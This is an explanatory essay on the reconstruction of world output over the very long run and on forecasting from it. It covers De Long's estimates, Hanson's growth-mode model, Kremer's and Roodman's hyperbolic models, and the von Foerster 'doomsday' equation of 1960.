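# Predicting the long-run future across economic growth transitions, and how confident a population can be of surviving them

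## Economic growth, doubling times and the long historical record

The world economy grew very slowly for most of human history, faster once people took up farming, and much faster again after the industrial revolution. Some economists expect another such jump. That prospect raises the questions of how far ahead anyone can predict if such a change may happen first, and how confident people living before it can be that they or their descendants will survive it.

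Suppose a traveller asks a farmer in 1500 to describe the world of 1900 and to say whether his family will still be there. The farmer has little to go on except the past. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long 1998) gives the best-known figures for output over the very long run. In one version of the series, world output grew by about half in the four centuries before 1500. If the farmer had expected the same growth again, his guess would have been too low by a factor of more than six, because output in 1900 was over nine times that of 1500. He would also have left out railways, telegraphs and factory towns. The world's population grew from about 425 million in 1500 to about 1.6 billion in 1900, which looks encouraging for his family, but the totals do not show whose descendants those people were.

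### World product and doubling time

World product, or gross world product, is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. It is the global version of gross domestic product (GDP), which Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* (2026) defines as total value added. Value added includes only what each producer adds to the materials it buys, so the wheat in a loaf of bread is not counted twice. To compare distant years and countries, statisticians adjust for inflation and differences in living costs, and express the results in international dollars. De Long's figures use international dollars at 1990 prices.

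An economy grows exponentially when it grows by the same proportion every year. If output starts at Y₀ and grows at a rate g, then after t years it stands at

Y(t) = Y₀ · e^(gt)

The doubling time T is the time an economy takes to double in size at its current growth rate. Setting e^(gT) equal to 2 gives

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

An economy growing 3.2% a year doubles in about 22 years (0.693 / 0.032) and multiplies its output roughly 23 times in a century.

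The formula can also be used to calculate the average growth rate, and hence the doubling time, from output at two dates. In the version of the series used above, world product rose from about $147 billion in 1100 to $218 billion in 1500, which implies a growth rate of 0.1% a year and a doubling time of roughly 700 years. From 1500 to 1900 the average rate was 0.56% and the doubling time about 124 years, though growth accelerated a good deal towards the end of the period.

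### Estimating output where nobody kept accounts

Scholars estimate past world output by multiplying an estimate of the population by a guess at income per person, because nobody recorded output in 10,000 BCE and most places still had no records of it in 1800.

The guess is more plausible than it sounds, because of an argument that goes back to Thomas Malthus. When a village finds a better way to grow grain, everyone eats more for a while, and more children survive. The larger population then has to share the same land, so food per person falls until it is back near the level that just keeps the population steady. In an economy like that, income per person barely changes over the centuries, and population tracks total output. Historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death killed much of the population, which gives the argument some support.

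Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, relies on this link in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), where he measures world product in numbers of people living at subsistence. He adds that the link has weakened in the last century or so, as wealth has grown faster than population.

The simplest way to estimate early world product is to multiply population by income per person. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, David Roodman (2020), then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and earlier. With the usual population figure of 4 million for 10,000 BCE, this gives a world product of $1.6 billion.

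De Long tried to improve on the assumption of a flat subsistence income. He started from world figures for 1820 to 1992, which the economic historian Angus Maddison had compiled by 1995. De Long noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, population growth and income per person moved closely together, with each extra percentage point of annual population growth corresponding to about $1,165 more income per person. If this relationship reflects a Malthusian dependence of births and deaths on income, one can use the estimated population growth of an ancient century to infer its income. Under this rule, a population growing at 0.1% a year had an income per person about $117 higher than one that was not growing.

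De Long then made a second, more important adjustment. Standard measures value past output at recent prices, which doesn't account for the many goods available today that could not be bought at any price in 1800. He estimated that about three-quarters of present spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist then, so he multiplied growth since 1800 by a further factor of four. He called this choice somewhat arbitrary and also published the series without it, labelled "ex-Nordhaus" after the economist William Nordhaus, who had argued for such corrections. A third series keeps the factor of four but follows Maddison in holding income constant before 1500.

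| Year | Population (millions) | World product, preferred series | Without the new-goods adjustment | Constant income before 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.37 | 1.38 | 0.46 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 18.5 | 68.7 | 19.5 |
| 1500 | 425 | 58.7 | 218 | 48.7 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 1,103 | 2,052 | 1,103 |
| 2000 | 6,272 | 41,017 | 38,282 | 41,017 |

*De Long's three series, in billions of 1990 international dollars.*

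The first two series differ almost fourfold, or by about two doublings, at every early date. All of that difference arises after 1800, so it changes how fast growth appears in the industrial era. Between 1800 and 2000, world product doubled every 25 years on average with the adjustment and every 34 years without it.

Later researchers disagree about which series to use. Hanson uses the preferred series. Toby Newberry, who reviewed the available datasets in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (2023), uses the unadjusted one because the factor of four is openly arbitrary. Roodman drops the adjustment for a better reason: goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800, and nobody knows by how much, so correcting only the last two centuries exaggerates recent growth relative to earlier growth. The farmer's figures above come from the unadjusted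 series. With the adjustment, output in 1900 was nearly nineteen times that of 1500, which makes his forecast look even worse.

### How few observations there are

Everything above depends on the population estimates, and these are poor. De Long lists 56 dates, only fifteen of them before the year 1. Three of those fifteen cover the whole period before 10,000 BCE, which is about 99% of the million years.

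All three population estimates come from a 1960 magazine article by the ecologist Edward Deevey, who multiplied a guessed population density by a guessed inhabited area. For 300,000 BCE, he multiplied 0.012 people per square kilometre by 85 million square kilometres to get about one million people. Hanson dismissed these numbers as forty-year-old speculations and replaced them with two newer estimates. The first, from genetic evidence, was about ten thousand people two million years ago. The second, from a 1984 paper by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss, was half a million people around 750,000 BCE.

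The estimates proposed to replace Deevey's may be no better. Roodman points out that genetic evidence of that kind measures only the breeding population from which living people descend, and that many other humans may have been alive at the time. He also redid Weiss's multiplication and found that 34.5 million square kilometres of inhabited land at 0.28 people per square kilometre gives about 9.65 million people, roughly nineteen times the half million that Weiss printed. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss said he supposed the paper contained an error. So Roodman went back to Deevey's estimates, because nobody had obviously improved on them.

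Newberry traces most estimates of world population from 10,000 BCE onwards to a single book, the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy and Jones relied heavily on estimates that were already decades old, especially a 1948 study of medieval Britain. They based their figure for the time before 10,000 BCE partly on how densely gorillas live today, and joked that on rare occasions they had "pulled figures out of the sky". The economist Michael Kremer took most of his 1993 population series from them, De Long took his from Kremer, and Hanson took his from De Long. Maddison used the atlas to fill gaps and drew on it for nearly everything before 1500. HYDE, a database that climate modellers use, is close to a copy of the atlas for the earlier centuries.

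This history explains why published population series rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap. The main exception is one estimate for about 5000 BCE that is eight times the others. Because the series copy from one another, their agreement is little evidence that they are accurate. De Long warned that the closeness of the figures does not mean that they are correct, "just that they are the same".

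HYDE gives its estimates an error band of 1% either way for the year 2000, 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and close to 100% for 10,000 BCE. These bands are based partly on its compilers' own judgement.

De Long estimated early incomes per person by projecting back from a nineteenth-century relationship, and Maddison later published separate estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 that can be used to check them. In Maddison's estimates, average income falls from $467 to $453 over the first thousand years and then rises to $566. In De Long's, it rises from $404 to $494 and then only to $512. The levels are close, but the two disagree about which period saw the improvement. Roodman thinks De Long's method was doubtful from the start, because it applies a pattern from the century when populations were escaping the Malthusian trap to the millennia they spent inside it. He admits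 that his own interpolation wrongly shows world income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, across the Black Death. In a reprint of his paper, Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), De Long wrote that it was time for an update because his thinking had changed.

People use the numbers anyway. The research group AI Impacts based an analysis of accelerating growth on De Long's series, and its *Historical economic growth trends* states that the group had not examined the estimates in depth but found them plausible.

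The poor data does not much affect the broad outline. In the unadjusted series, world product doubled nearly fifteen times between 10,000 BCE and 2000. If the true population in 10,000 BCE was half or twice the accepted figure, the count changes by one. Evidence from outside the series also supports the two great speed-ups. Newberry cites a 2011 genetic study which found that population growth increased fivefold with the invention of agriculture. The industrial speed-up happened late enough for Maddison to measure much of it from records.

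The shape of the curve between those events is less certain. The demographer John Durand graded the historical estimates of the economist Colin Clark and gave most of them a D, meaning that Clark had assumed a rate of population growth and had no data for that time and place. A smooth exponential will fit numbers made that way well, but the fit mainly reflects what Clark assumed. Similarly, income per person may well have been flat before 1800, but the people who drew that flat line mostly assumed it. So a claim that growth was steady between 5000 BCE and 1500, or gently accelerating throughout, requires stronger evidence than a claim that it was far slower than today.

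### World growth today

In the newest official forecast, dated 4 December 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, projected world growth of 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for each of the next two years. Its forecast for 2026 had been 2.9% in September, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reported that the International Monetary Fund's October forecast was 3.1%, after growth of 3.5% in 2025. At these rates, world product would double in about 20 to 24 years, which is consistent with its doubling between 2000 and 2019.

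The OECD also estimated that artificial intelligence could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. If output growth rose by the full 0.6 points, the doubling time would fall from 22 years to about 18. The historical change was far larger, as today's growth rate is more than thirty times that of the four centuries before 1500.

Hanson reads the long record as a few eras of steady growth, while others see growth accelerating continuously as the economy gets larger. In Hanson's account, a growth mode, such as foraging, farming or industry, is a long period in which the economy grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. A transition is the comparatively short passage from one growth mode to a much faster one.

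## History as a sequence of steady growth eras

Historians had long described the past as a few eras of growth, and some had drawn exponential curves beside population charts. Hanson could find nobody who had fitted this idea to data, so he did. He noted that economists already use exponential growth to describe single periods, such as the last half-century of world output or the spread of humans before farming. If each period is roughly exponential, the whole record might be a few exponentials, each taking over from the one before.

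### Adding exponentials together

In the version of his paper dated May 2000, Hanson worked with 54 estimates of world product between two million BCE and 2000. He first modelled them as a sum:

Y(t) = A₁ · 2^(t/T₁) + A₂ · 2^(t/T₂) + …

Each term has its own size A and doubling time T. At the start, nearly all output comes from a large term that grows slowly. A tiny term with a much shorter doubling time makes no visible difference for thousands of years. Then it overtakes the large one, and from that point total output grows at the faster rate. Hanson chose the sizes and doubling times that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of output, so a factor-of-two error counts as much in 5000 BCE as in 1950.

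Four exponential terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%. The 860-year term became the largest around 4700 BCE, the 58-year term in 1730 and the 15-year term in 1903. Hanson also tried a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Its average error was 10%, and it reached infinity in 2004.

Three of the four terms seem to correspond to foraging, farming and industry. The 58-year term is harder to interpret, and Hanson thought it was probably there only to slow down the last transition. If only a 15-year exponential is added to an 860-year one, the growth rate makes most of its climb within about a century. The real climb took longer, so the sum needs an extra term.

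### Letting one era pass slowly into the next

To avoid the extra term, Hanson replaced the plus sign with a formula that economists use to describe how easily one thing can stand in for another. It is called the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form:

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old growth mode, y is the new one, and the power a controls how they combine. When a is 1, the formula is the plain sum again. When a is very large, C equals whichever of x and y is bigger, so the economy switches to the new growth rate the moment y overtakes x. As a falls towards zero, the switch takes longer. Hanson joined three modes by putting one of these formulas inside another.

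The effect of a is easiest to see in the growth rate of C, which is a weighted average of the growth rates of the two modes:

g = (1 − w) · g_old + w · g_new, where w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

The weight w climbs from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve and passes one half on the date when x and y are equal. Since x and y are both exponentials, the time w takes to go from 10% to 90% is

4.4 / (a · (g_new − g_old)) years

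Hanson's fit gave a = 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming, which makes that transition about 2,400 years long, or less than three doublings of the farming economy. For the change from farming to industry, it gave a = 0.094, which makes the transition about 430 years long, from around 1805 to 2235. The industrial transition is shorter in years, but the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years in this fit, so the transition lasts 68 doublings. Hanson therefore calls the farming transition sharp and the industrial one gradual.

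He explained the difference in economic terms. Foragers and farmers competed for the same land and labour, so farming mostly replaced foraging. But farming and industry helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better tools to farms.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of speed on arrival | Doublings of output | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
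| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | unknown | about 16 | unknown |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 7.3 | 8.9 | unknown |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 7.2 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

*Hanson's CES fit, May 2000.*

A jump of 7.9 doublings in speed means farming doubled about 246 times as fast as foraging (2^7.9). The other two jumps are increases of about 152 and 144 times. The output column compares world product at the end of an era with what the earlier modes alone would have produced by then. Brain size isn't part of the economy, and Hanson included it only as a rough guide to what came before humans.

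Both models have eight adjustable parameters. Hanson prefers the CES version, which fits slightly better, with an average error of 1.7%. The improvement is tiny compared with the errors in the data, which are tens of percent for most of the record, so a better argument for the CES version is that it doesn't need the unexplained 58-year mode.

But the CES version is also puzzling, because industry does not begin to dominate until 2020. Taken literally, this would mean that the world economy of 2000 was still mainly agricultural. Hanson accepted that the "old" mode must therefore include much of the non-farming economy, but the formula makes even that reading difficult. When x and y are equal, C is 2^(1/a) times either one, which is about 1,600 times when a = 0.094. Each mode alone would therefore account for less than a thousandth of output in 2020, so nobody could divide the economy into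 old and new parts and check which was bigger. The date marks the midpoint of a fitted curve. The 6.3-year doubling time is the far end of the same curve and corresponds to growth of nearly 12% a year, which the world economy has never reached.

### How firm the earlier eras are

The table's entry for the forager era depends almost entirely on three population figures: ten thousand people two million years ago, half a million around 750,000 BCE, and four million in 10,000 BCE. A population that starts at ten thousand and doubles every 224,000 years reaches about 480,000 by 750,000 BCE, so the middle figure closely fits steady growth.

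The middle figure is Weiss's, which appears to contain a multiplication mistake. On the corrected figure of 9.65 million, the human population would have risen quickly and then fallen by more than half, leaving no steady forager era to compare with the later ones. The corrected figure may be no more accurate, but either way there is very little evidence that the forager population grew at a constant rate.

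The starting date matters just as much. Hanson starts the foraging era two million years ago, with the first members of the human genus. If it starts instead with *Homo sapiens*, about 300,000 years ago and again with ten thousand people, the population doubles about every 33,000 years. The jump from brain growth to foraging is then about 1,000-fold and the jump from foraging to farming about 37-fold, compared with 152 and 246 in the table.

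Hanson derived the brain era himself from two trends in the fossil record. The mass of the largest animal has doubled about every 70 million years, and brain volume relative to body size about every 50 million. Together they imply that the largest brain doubles every 34 million years. He included this era because an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until brains reached human size. Hal Finney's (2004) mailing-list post *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* forwarded a later essay in which Hanson added the expansion of the universe as a still earlier mode. The universe doubles every ten billion years and has barely completed one doubling, so this mode does not fit the pattern of roughly seven to sixteen doublings per era. Hanson left out the growth of life before animals because too little is known about it.

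*The Outside View isn't magic*, a 2017 essay, objects mainly to this freedom to choose. With so few cases, selected afterwards, the regularity could easily be a coincidence. The essay adds that historians and biologists already have reasonable explanations for each event, and that these explanations have little to do with one another. For example, a new trove of documents about the industrial revolution would not change anyone's view of how farming began, although one reader replied that a big enough trove might.

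Hanson counts a change as a new growth mode only if it altered the growth rate of the whole economy, and he thinks fire, writing, cities and steam engines did not. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he argues that most improvements affect one part of a large system, and making one part much better improves the whole only a little. Thousands of such improvements average out into smooth growth. World output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and he could find no technology that had visibly changed that growth.

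He also tried to check the model against archaeology in a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*. He argued that if transitions resemble one another, growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until it neared its full farming-era rate 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. Other researchers had proposed a sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. Hanson cited then-recent finds that made the change look gradual, including a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of objects typical of much later sites.

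The finds count against a sudden revolution, but they are hard to reconcile with the CES fit, in which a = 2.4 puts most of the farming transition between about 6000 and 3700 BCE. They are also evidence about tools and settlements rather than growth in output. People may have behaved in modern ways for a very long time without their population growing any faster.

### Why growth might come in steps

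Even a perfect fit would not explain why an economy's growth rate changes. A sum of exponentials can be derived from a simple set of differential equations, but Roodman points out that Hanson does not justify his model this way. Roodman also points out that the model implies the forces behind farming and industry were already at work in our ape-like ancestors two million years ago and only needed time to grow to a measurable size.

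That can't be literally true. The farming term of the CES fit halves every 909 years going backwards, so before about 25,000 BCE it is less than one person. Something must have started the faster process, and its timing needs explaining.

Hanson suggests that each growth mode needs an economy of a minimum size, density or level of technology. People cannot settle and farm until they can find enough food in one place, and perhaps industry cannot begin until there are enough farmers to support many specialised trades. In a variant of this idea, people stumble on a new mode by chance, and they make more attempts in a larger economy. Either way, a transition should come when output reaches roughly a certain scale, whatever the date. Hanson's plot of the growth rate against the size of the economy looks something like a staircase, with the rate staying flat while output rises a few hundredfold,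 then stepping up.

His other suggestion concerns how useful knowledge spreads. If the industrial mode existed on a small scale before it affected total output, something should already have been doubling every 6 to 15 years while the economy as a whole was still growing slowly. Scientific publishing comes close. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. Between 1650 and 1750, journals and scientific societies both doubled about every 30 years. The number of important discoveries has doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10.

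Farmers passed on seeds and tools mainly to their neighbours, while specialists can pass ideas to one another across a continent. Hanson thinks this faster diffusion may be what distinguishes the industrial era. His evidence is that the number of journals doubled about every 15 years, which he called weak support. Journals could also have multiplied because people were getting richer, and someone who looks through enough series will find one that doubles at that rate.

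The same explanation extends to earlier transitions, as a reader of *The Outside View isn't magic* argued in reply to the claim that the transitions have nothing in common. Culture let early humans copy useful habits from one another without waiting for genes to change. Settled farming let people accumulate equipment and trade over longer distances, which spread new practices faster. On this account, growth sped up each time a society became large or dense enough to support a better way of spreading innovations.

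This explanation is plausible and gives the eras a common cause. But nobody has measured how quickly innovations spread among foragers, and it includes no estimate of how large an economy must be before the next method becomes possible. Without that estimate, the only way to date a new era is to assume it will resemble the old ones.

### Estimating the next era

Hanson assumes that the next jump in speed will be about as large as an earlier jump, and that the industrial era will last for about as many doublings as an earlier era. He uses each past case as one sample value for the future and does not fit a probability distribution.

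The speed calculation is short. The industrial doubling time in the CES fit is 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days. Dividing by the three earlier jumps gives:

- 2,300 / 152 ≈ 15 days, if the next jump resembles the one from brain growth to foraging
- 2,300 / 246 ≈ 9 days, if it resembles the one from foraging to farming
- 2,300 / 144 ≈ 16 days, if it resembles the one from farming to industry

Hanson gives these as 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks and calls the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The precision comes from three jumps in growth rate that happen to be similar, and one of them compares brain growth with population growth.

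The end of the industrial era is harder to date. If the era lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, it should already have ended, in 1976 or 1996. If it lasted for sixteen doublings, as the brain era did, it would end in 2072. Hanson then tried counting only the doublings of the industrial term after it becomes dominant. Starting in 2020 and allowing 6.3 years per doubling, he got end dates of 2067 and 2075 from the two earlier human eras and 2120 from brain growth.

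The industrial era's total already exceeds those of both earlier eras, but with only three cases this is weak evidence that a transition is overdue. If all three totals came from the same distribution, the latest would have a one in three chance of being the largest.

The choice of model matters more than any of this. In the sum of exponentials, the 58-year term counts as an era, which adds two small jumps to the list. The next doubling time could then be about three weeks, five weeks, a year or four years, and the sample dates run from 1963 to 2162. Across both models, which fit the past almost equally well, the longest and shortest doubling times for the next era differ by a factor of more than 100.

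The published forecast has changed along with the modelling. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time between one month and four years, starting within the next 50 years or so. The May 2000 paper gives a doubling time of weeks. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says the record weakly suggests a doubling time of "days, not years".

In the IEEE Spectrum article, he describes the earlier jumps as 60- to 250-fold and concludes that an economy now doubling every 15 years would soon double every week to every month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. His shorter range follows only from the 6.3-year doubling time. Today's doubling time of about 22 years would give roughly one to four months.

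Any of these figures would still be a huge change. In the essay that Finney forwarded, Hanson imagined a transition as gradual as the industrial one, with growth rising from 6% a year in 2040 to 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. The dates are only illustrative, but on this path growth would go from unremarkable to overwhelming within a few years.

Finney saw a conflict with an earlier essay in which Hanson had concluded that the world takes a long time to absorb even a technology as useful as the computer, and that no single technology was likely to push the economy quickly into very fast growth. Hanson's answer depends on machines that can do almost everything workers do, which would remove the limit that human population growth puts on the economy. The growth record alone is not enough to determine whether such machines would be an exception.

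In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, saw no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern in their timing or speed, but thought Hanson's extrapolation was a reasonable best guess if they do. Hanson allows that the economy may be close to its final limits, in which case no faster mode is possible.

Even if the pattern continued, it could not last long. If the economy doubled every two weeks, an era of nine doublings would take about four months. After another 150-fold jump in the growth rate, the economy would double about every two hours, and that era would last less than a day. Roodman points out that an endless series of such jumps would take the economy to infinite size at a finite date, even though growth within each era is exponential. Hanson expects physical limits to stop the process first, within a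 few decades at most.

### The model's record as a forecaster

Hanson tested his models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and checking their predictions for the next century. World product in De Long's preferred series rose 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The sum of exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise. The CES model predicted only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in about 2060, forty years later than the fit to the full data did. Its estimate of the final industrial doubling time was almost unchanged, at 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that his models are better at estimating how fast the economy will grow in a new era than when that era will arrive.

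Hanson still preferred the CES model, although it did worse. The test is also easier than it looks. Hanson chose the formulas and the number of terms in the late 1990s, when he already knew what the twentieth century had been like. Industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so the models only had to extend a transition that had already started. De Long's adjustment for new kinds of goods also doubles the measured rise. Output grew less than nineteenfold over the century in De Long's unadjusted series, and it is unclear how well a model fitted to that series would have done.

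A harder test is to imagine someone using Hanson's method in 1700, before industrial growth appeared in the figures. Suppose this forecaster somehow had the CES table's values for brains, foraging and farming. The earlier jumps in growth rate would have suggested that the economy would double every four to six years in the next era. That is close to the 6.3 years in Hanson's fit, though several times faster than any growth the world has sustained so far. The only human precedent for timing would have been the forager era, which lasted 8.9 doublings. If farming lasted as many doublings, at 909 years each from 4856 BCE, it would end in about 3230 CE. That date would have been too late by only one or two doublings, which is more than a thousand years.

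Growth since 2000 is a good test of Hanson's model because he could not have fitted the model to it. In the CES fit, growth is still accelerating towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. The fitted values imply that world product would rise about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019 and grow almost 6% in 2026. In Roodman's figures, it only doubled between 2000 and 2019, and the latest official forecast for 2026 is 3.2%. De Long's adjustment for new goods would add about 0.7 percentage points a year, too little to close the gap. The plain sum of exponentials, in which growth has settled at one doubling every 15 years, is closer but still overestimates growth.

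## The rival reading: one long acceleration

In the rival reading, there are no separate eras: growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and farming and industry are periods when it sped up more than usual. Roodman plots world product against the number of years left until 2050, using logarithmic scales on both axes. A single straight line fits well enough that the two revolutions look like small deviations from it. The line rises without limit as the date approaches 2050, but never reaches that year.

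### Why the curve reaches infinity

The model is one equation, in which y is the size of the economy or the population, and s and B are constants:

growth rate = s · y^B

If B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on the economy's size, and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Whenever B is above 0, growth is hyperbolic and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

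The growth rate is the yearly increase divided by y, so the equation amounts to dy/dt = s · y^(1+B). Starting from a size y₀, the solution is

y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

The bracket shrinks by the same amount every year. When it reaches zero, y is infinite. If g₀ is the growth rate at the start, this happens after

1 / (B · g₀) years

The economy reaches infinite size in finite time in this model because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. With B equal to 1, that fraction is half. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next ones take 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and the whole endless series takes 200 years. With B at 0.55, the fraction is about 68%, and the series takes about 3.2 times as long as the first doubling. A smaller B delays the date of infinite size, but the date remains finite as long as B is above 0. An economy growing at today's 3.2% with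 B at 0.55 would get there in 57 years, around 2083.

### More people, more ideas

In 1993, Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation for why growth would behave this way. If a farmer works out a better way to rotate crops, every other farmer can use the method and she loses nothing, whereas a loaf of bread is gone once someone eats it. If each person has the same small chance of having a useful idea, a population twice as large has twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them.

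Kremer combined this with Malthus. Let technology A grow at a rate proportional to the population P:

growth rate of A = c · P

Land is fixed, so extra workers add less and less, and output is A · P^α with α below 1. Population rises until income per person is back at subsistence. For that to stay true as technology improves, population has to grow at 1/(1 − α) times the rate of technology, which gives

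growth rate of P = c · P / (1 − α)

This is the equation above with B equal to 1. Kremer fitted a more flexible version to population estimates going back a million years. Roodman reports that two of Kremer's estimates of B were 1.03 and 1.22.

Kremer also tested the theory without using the world totals. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut several populations off from one another. By 1500 the largest group, in Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The theory predicts this ranking, though it includes very few cases.

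The theory does worse within Eurasia. Industry began in Britain, even though China, India and France all had far more people. A defender can say that ideas circulated across the whole continent, so the theory doesn't predict where the breakthrough would come. But industry then took a very long time to reach China and India, which is odd if ideas circulated that freely.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

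Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, found the same pattern 33 years before Kremer. In *Doomsday*, they began with the usual view of animal populations, in which crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they run short of room and food, and then their number levels off. But people can talk and cooperate, so they supposed that a larger human population might be better at overcoming its environment and therefore grow faster.

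They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula:

population = 179 billion / (years left until doomsday)^0.99

An exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a B of 1.01, almost exactly Kremer's theoretical value. The typical error was about 7%, and population was predicted to become infinite at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. That date is 13 November 2026, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs 2026) that the choice of day was a joke.

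Applied to the past, the formula gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, not far from Deevey's guess of 125,000, but it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the population figures of his own day to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

The formula matched world population well for the next three decades. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population was indeed ahead of the formula, which gives 4.7 billion people for that year, when there were about 5 billion. According to the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, the formula began to go wrong around 1993. For November 2025 it gives 179 billion people, but the real figure was a little over 8 billion.

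The growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. In *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, Lehman, Loberg and colleagues (2021) plot population growth against population and find an upward trend that lasted 12,000 years and turned abruptly downward in the mid-1960s. Population was above the formula's curve at the time, so the slowdown took about thirty years to show up in the totals. By 1990 the formula required growth of 2.7% a year, but the actual rate had been falling for 25 years.

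The immediate cause was that women had fewer children. Lehman and colleagues point to new methods of birth control, women's growing part in paid work and education, and medicine and sanitation that reduced child deaths. According to United Nations figures cited by Roodman, births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

Von Foerster and colleagues had asked for something similar. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for holding population at a fixed level, and calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate roughly in half. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) notes that the birth rate has fallen by about half since 1960, though no such mechanism exists. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026) recalls a discussion with von Foerster, who meant the paper partly to show that past data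 cannot predict a system able to adapt. The call for a peoplo-stat supports that account. But von Foerster's paper also claims to predict doomsday to within about ten years, and many readers took the curve seriously, with good reason, because it fitted the data.

In Kremer's terms, the Malthusian half of the mechanism failed when better technology began to make existing people richer instead of producing more people. Output stopped accelerating too, although it could in principle have continued, since larger populations may still have more ideas. World product has grown more slowly since the 1970s than in the decades just before.

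### Adding chance to the curve

Most people who had fitted such curves treated history as a smooth path plus some error. Roodman wanted a model in which accidents have consequences. A plague makes the economy smaller, and a smaller economy then grows more slowly for a long time afterwards. His model, which he wrote up in 2020 and posted as a preprint in 2026, is

dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

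The first term is the hyperbolic equation again. The second is a constant rate of decay, or growth if δ is positive. In the third, dW is a small random shock at every instant and σ sets the size of the shocks. Running the equation repeatedly produces many possible histories, including some in which people invent the wheel a thousand years earlier and some in which they never do. Roodman admits that he chose the exact form of the random term partly because it makes the equation solvable.

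In his preferred fit, which uses world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019, B is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. Half of the futures simulated from the 2019 world economy reach infinity by 2047, and the chance of never reaching it is about one in 10^69.

The result is fairly stable under changes to the ancient data. When Roodman lowered the early figures by up to 63%, and then raised them by up to 170%, the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. Recent data matter more. When he stopped the series in 2000, the median was 2031, and with De Long's figures in place of his own it was 2022, which passed without an explosion.

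Recent growth suggests that 2047 is also too early. By the formula 1 / (B · g₀), an economy with B at 0.55 and 28 years left before output becomes infinite should be growing at about 6.5% a year. The world economy grew at less than half that rate in 2019. Roodman's curve is fitted to the whole record, and recent growth has fallen well below it.

Other versions of the model fit worse. When Roodman included the three estimates from before 10,000 BCE and used annual figures after 1950, the model implied that humanity a million years ago had only about a 2% chance of ever reaching economic takeoff. When he applied the model to income per person, its median path reached infinity by 6600 BCE.

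He does not expect infinite output. He gives three reasons why the equation must fail before then:

- It treats innovation and investment as continuous and instantaneous. That is a reasonable approximation when growth is 1% a year, but not when it is 1% an hour.
- It assumes that people go on investing the same share of output however drastically their circumstances change.
- It ignores natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of resources that production wears down, output in one simulation rose towards infinity, exhausted the stock and collapsed to zero.

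Roodman quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who argued that infinities in a model are never real but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". He concludes that the world economy is less stable than it has appeared over the last two centuries, and that this instability could lead to either faster growth or decline.

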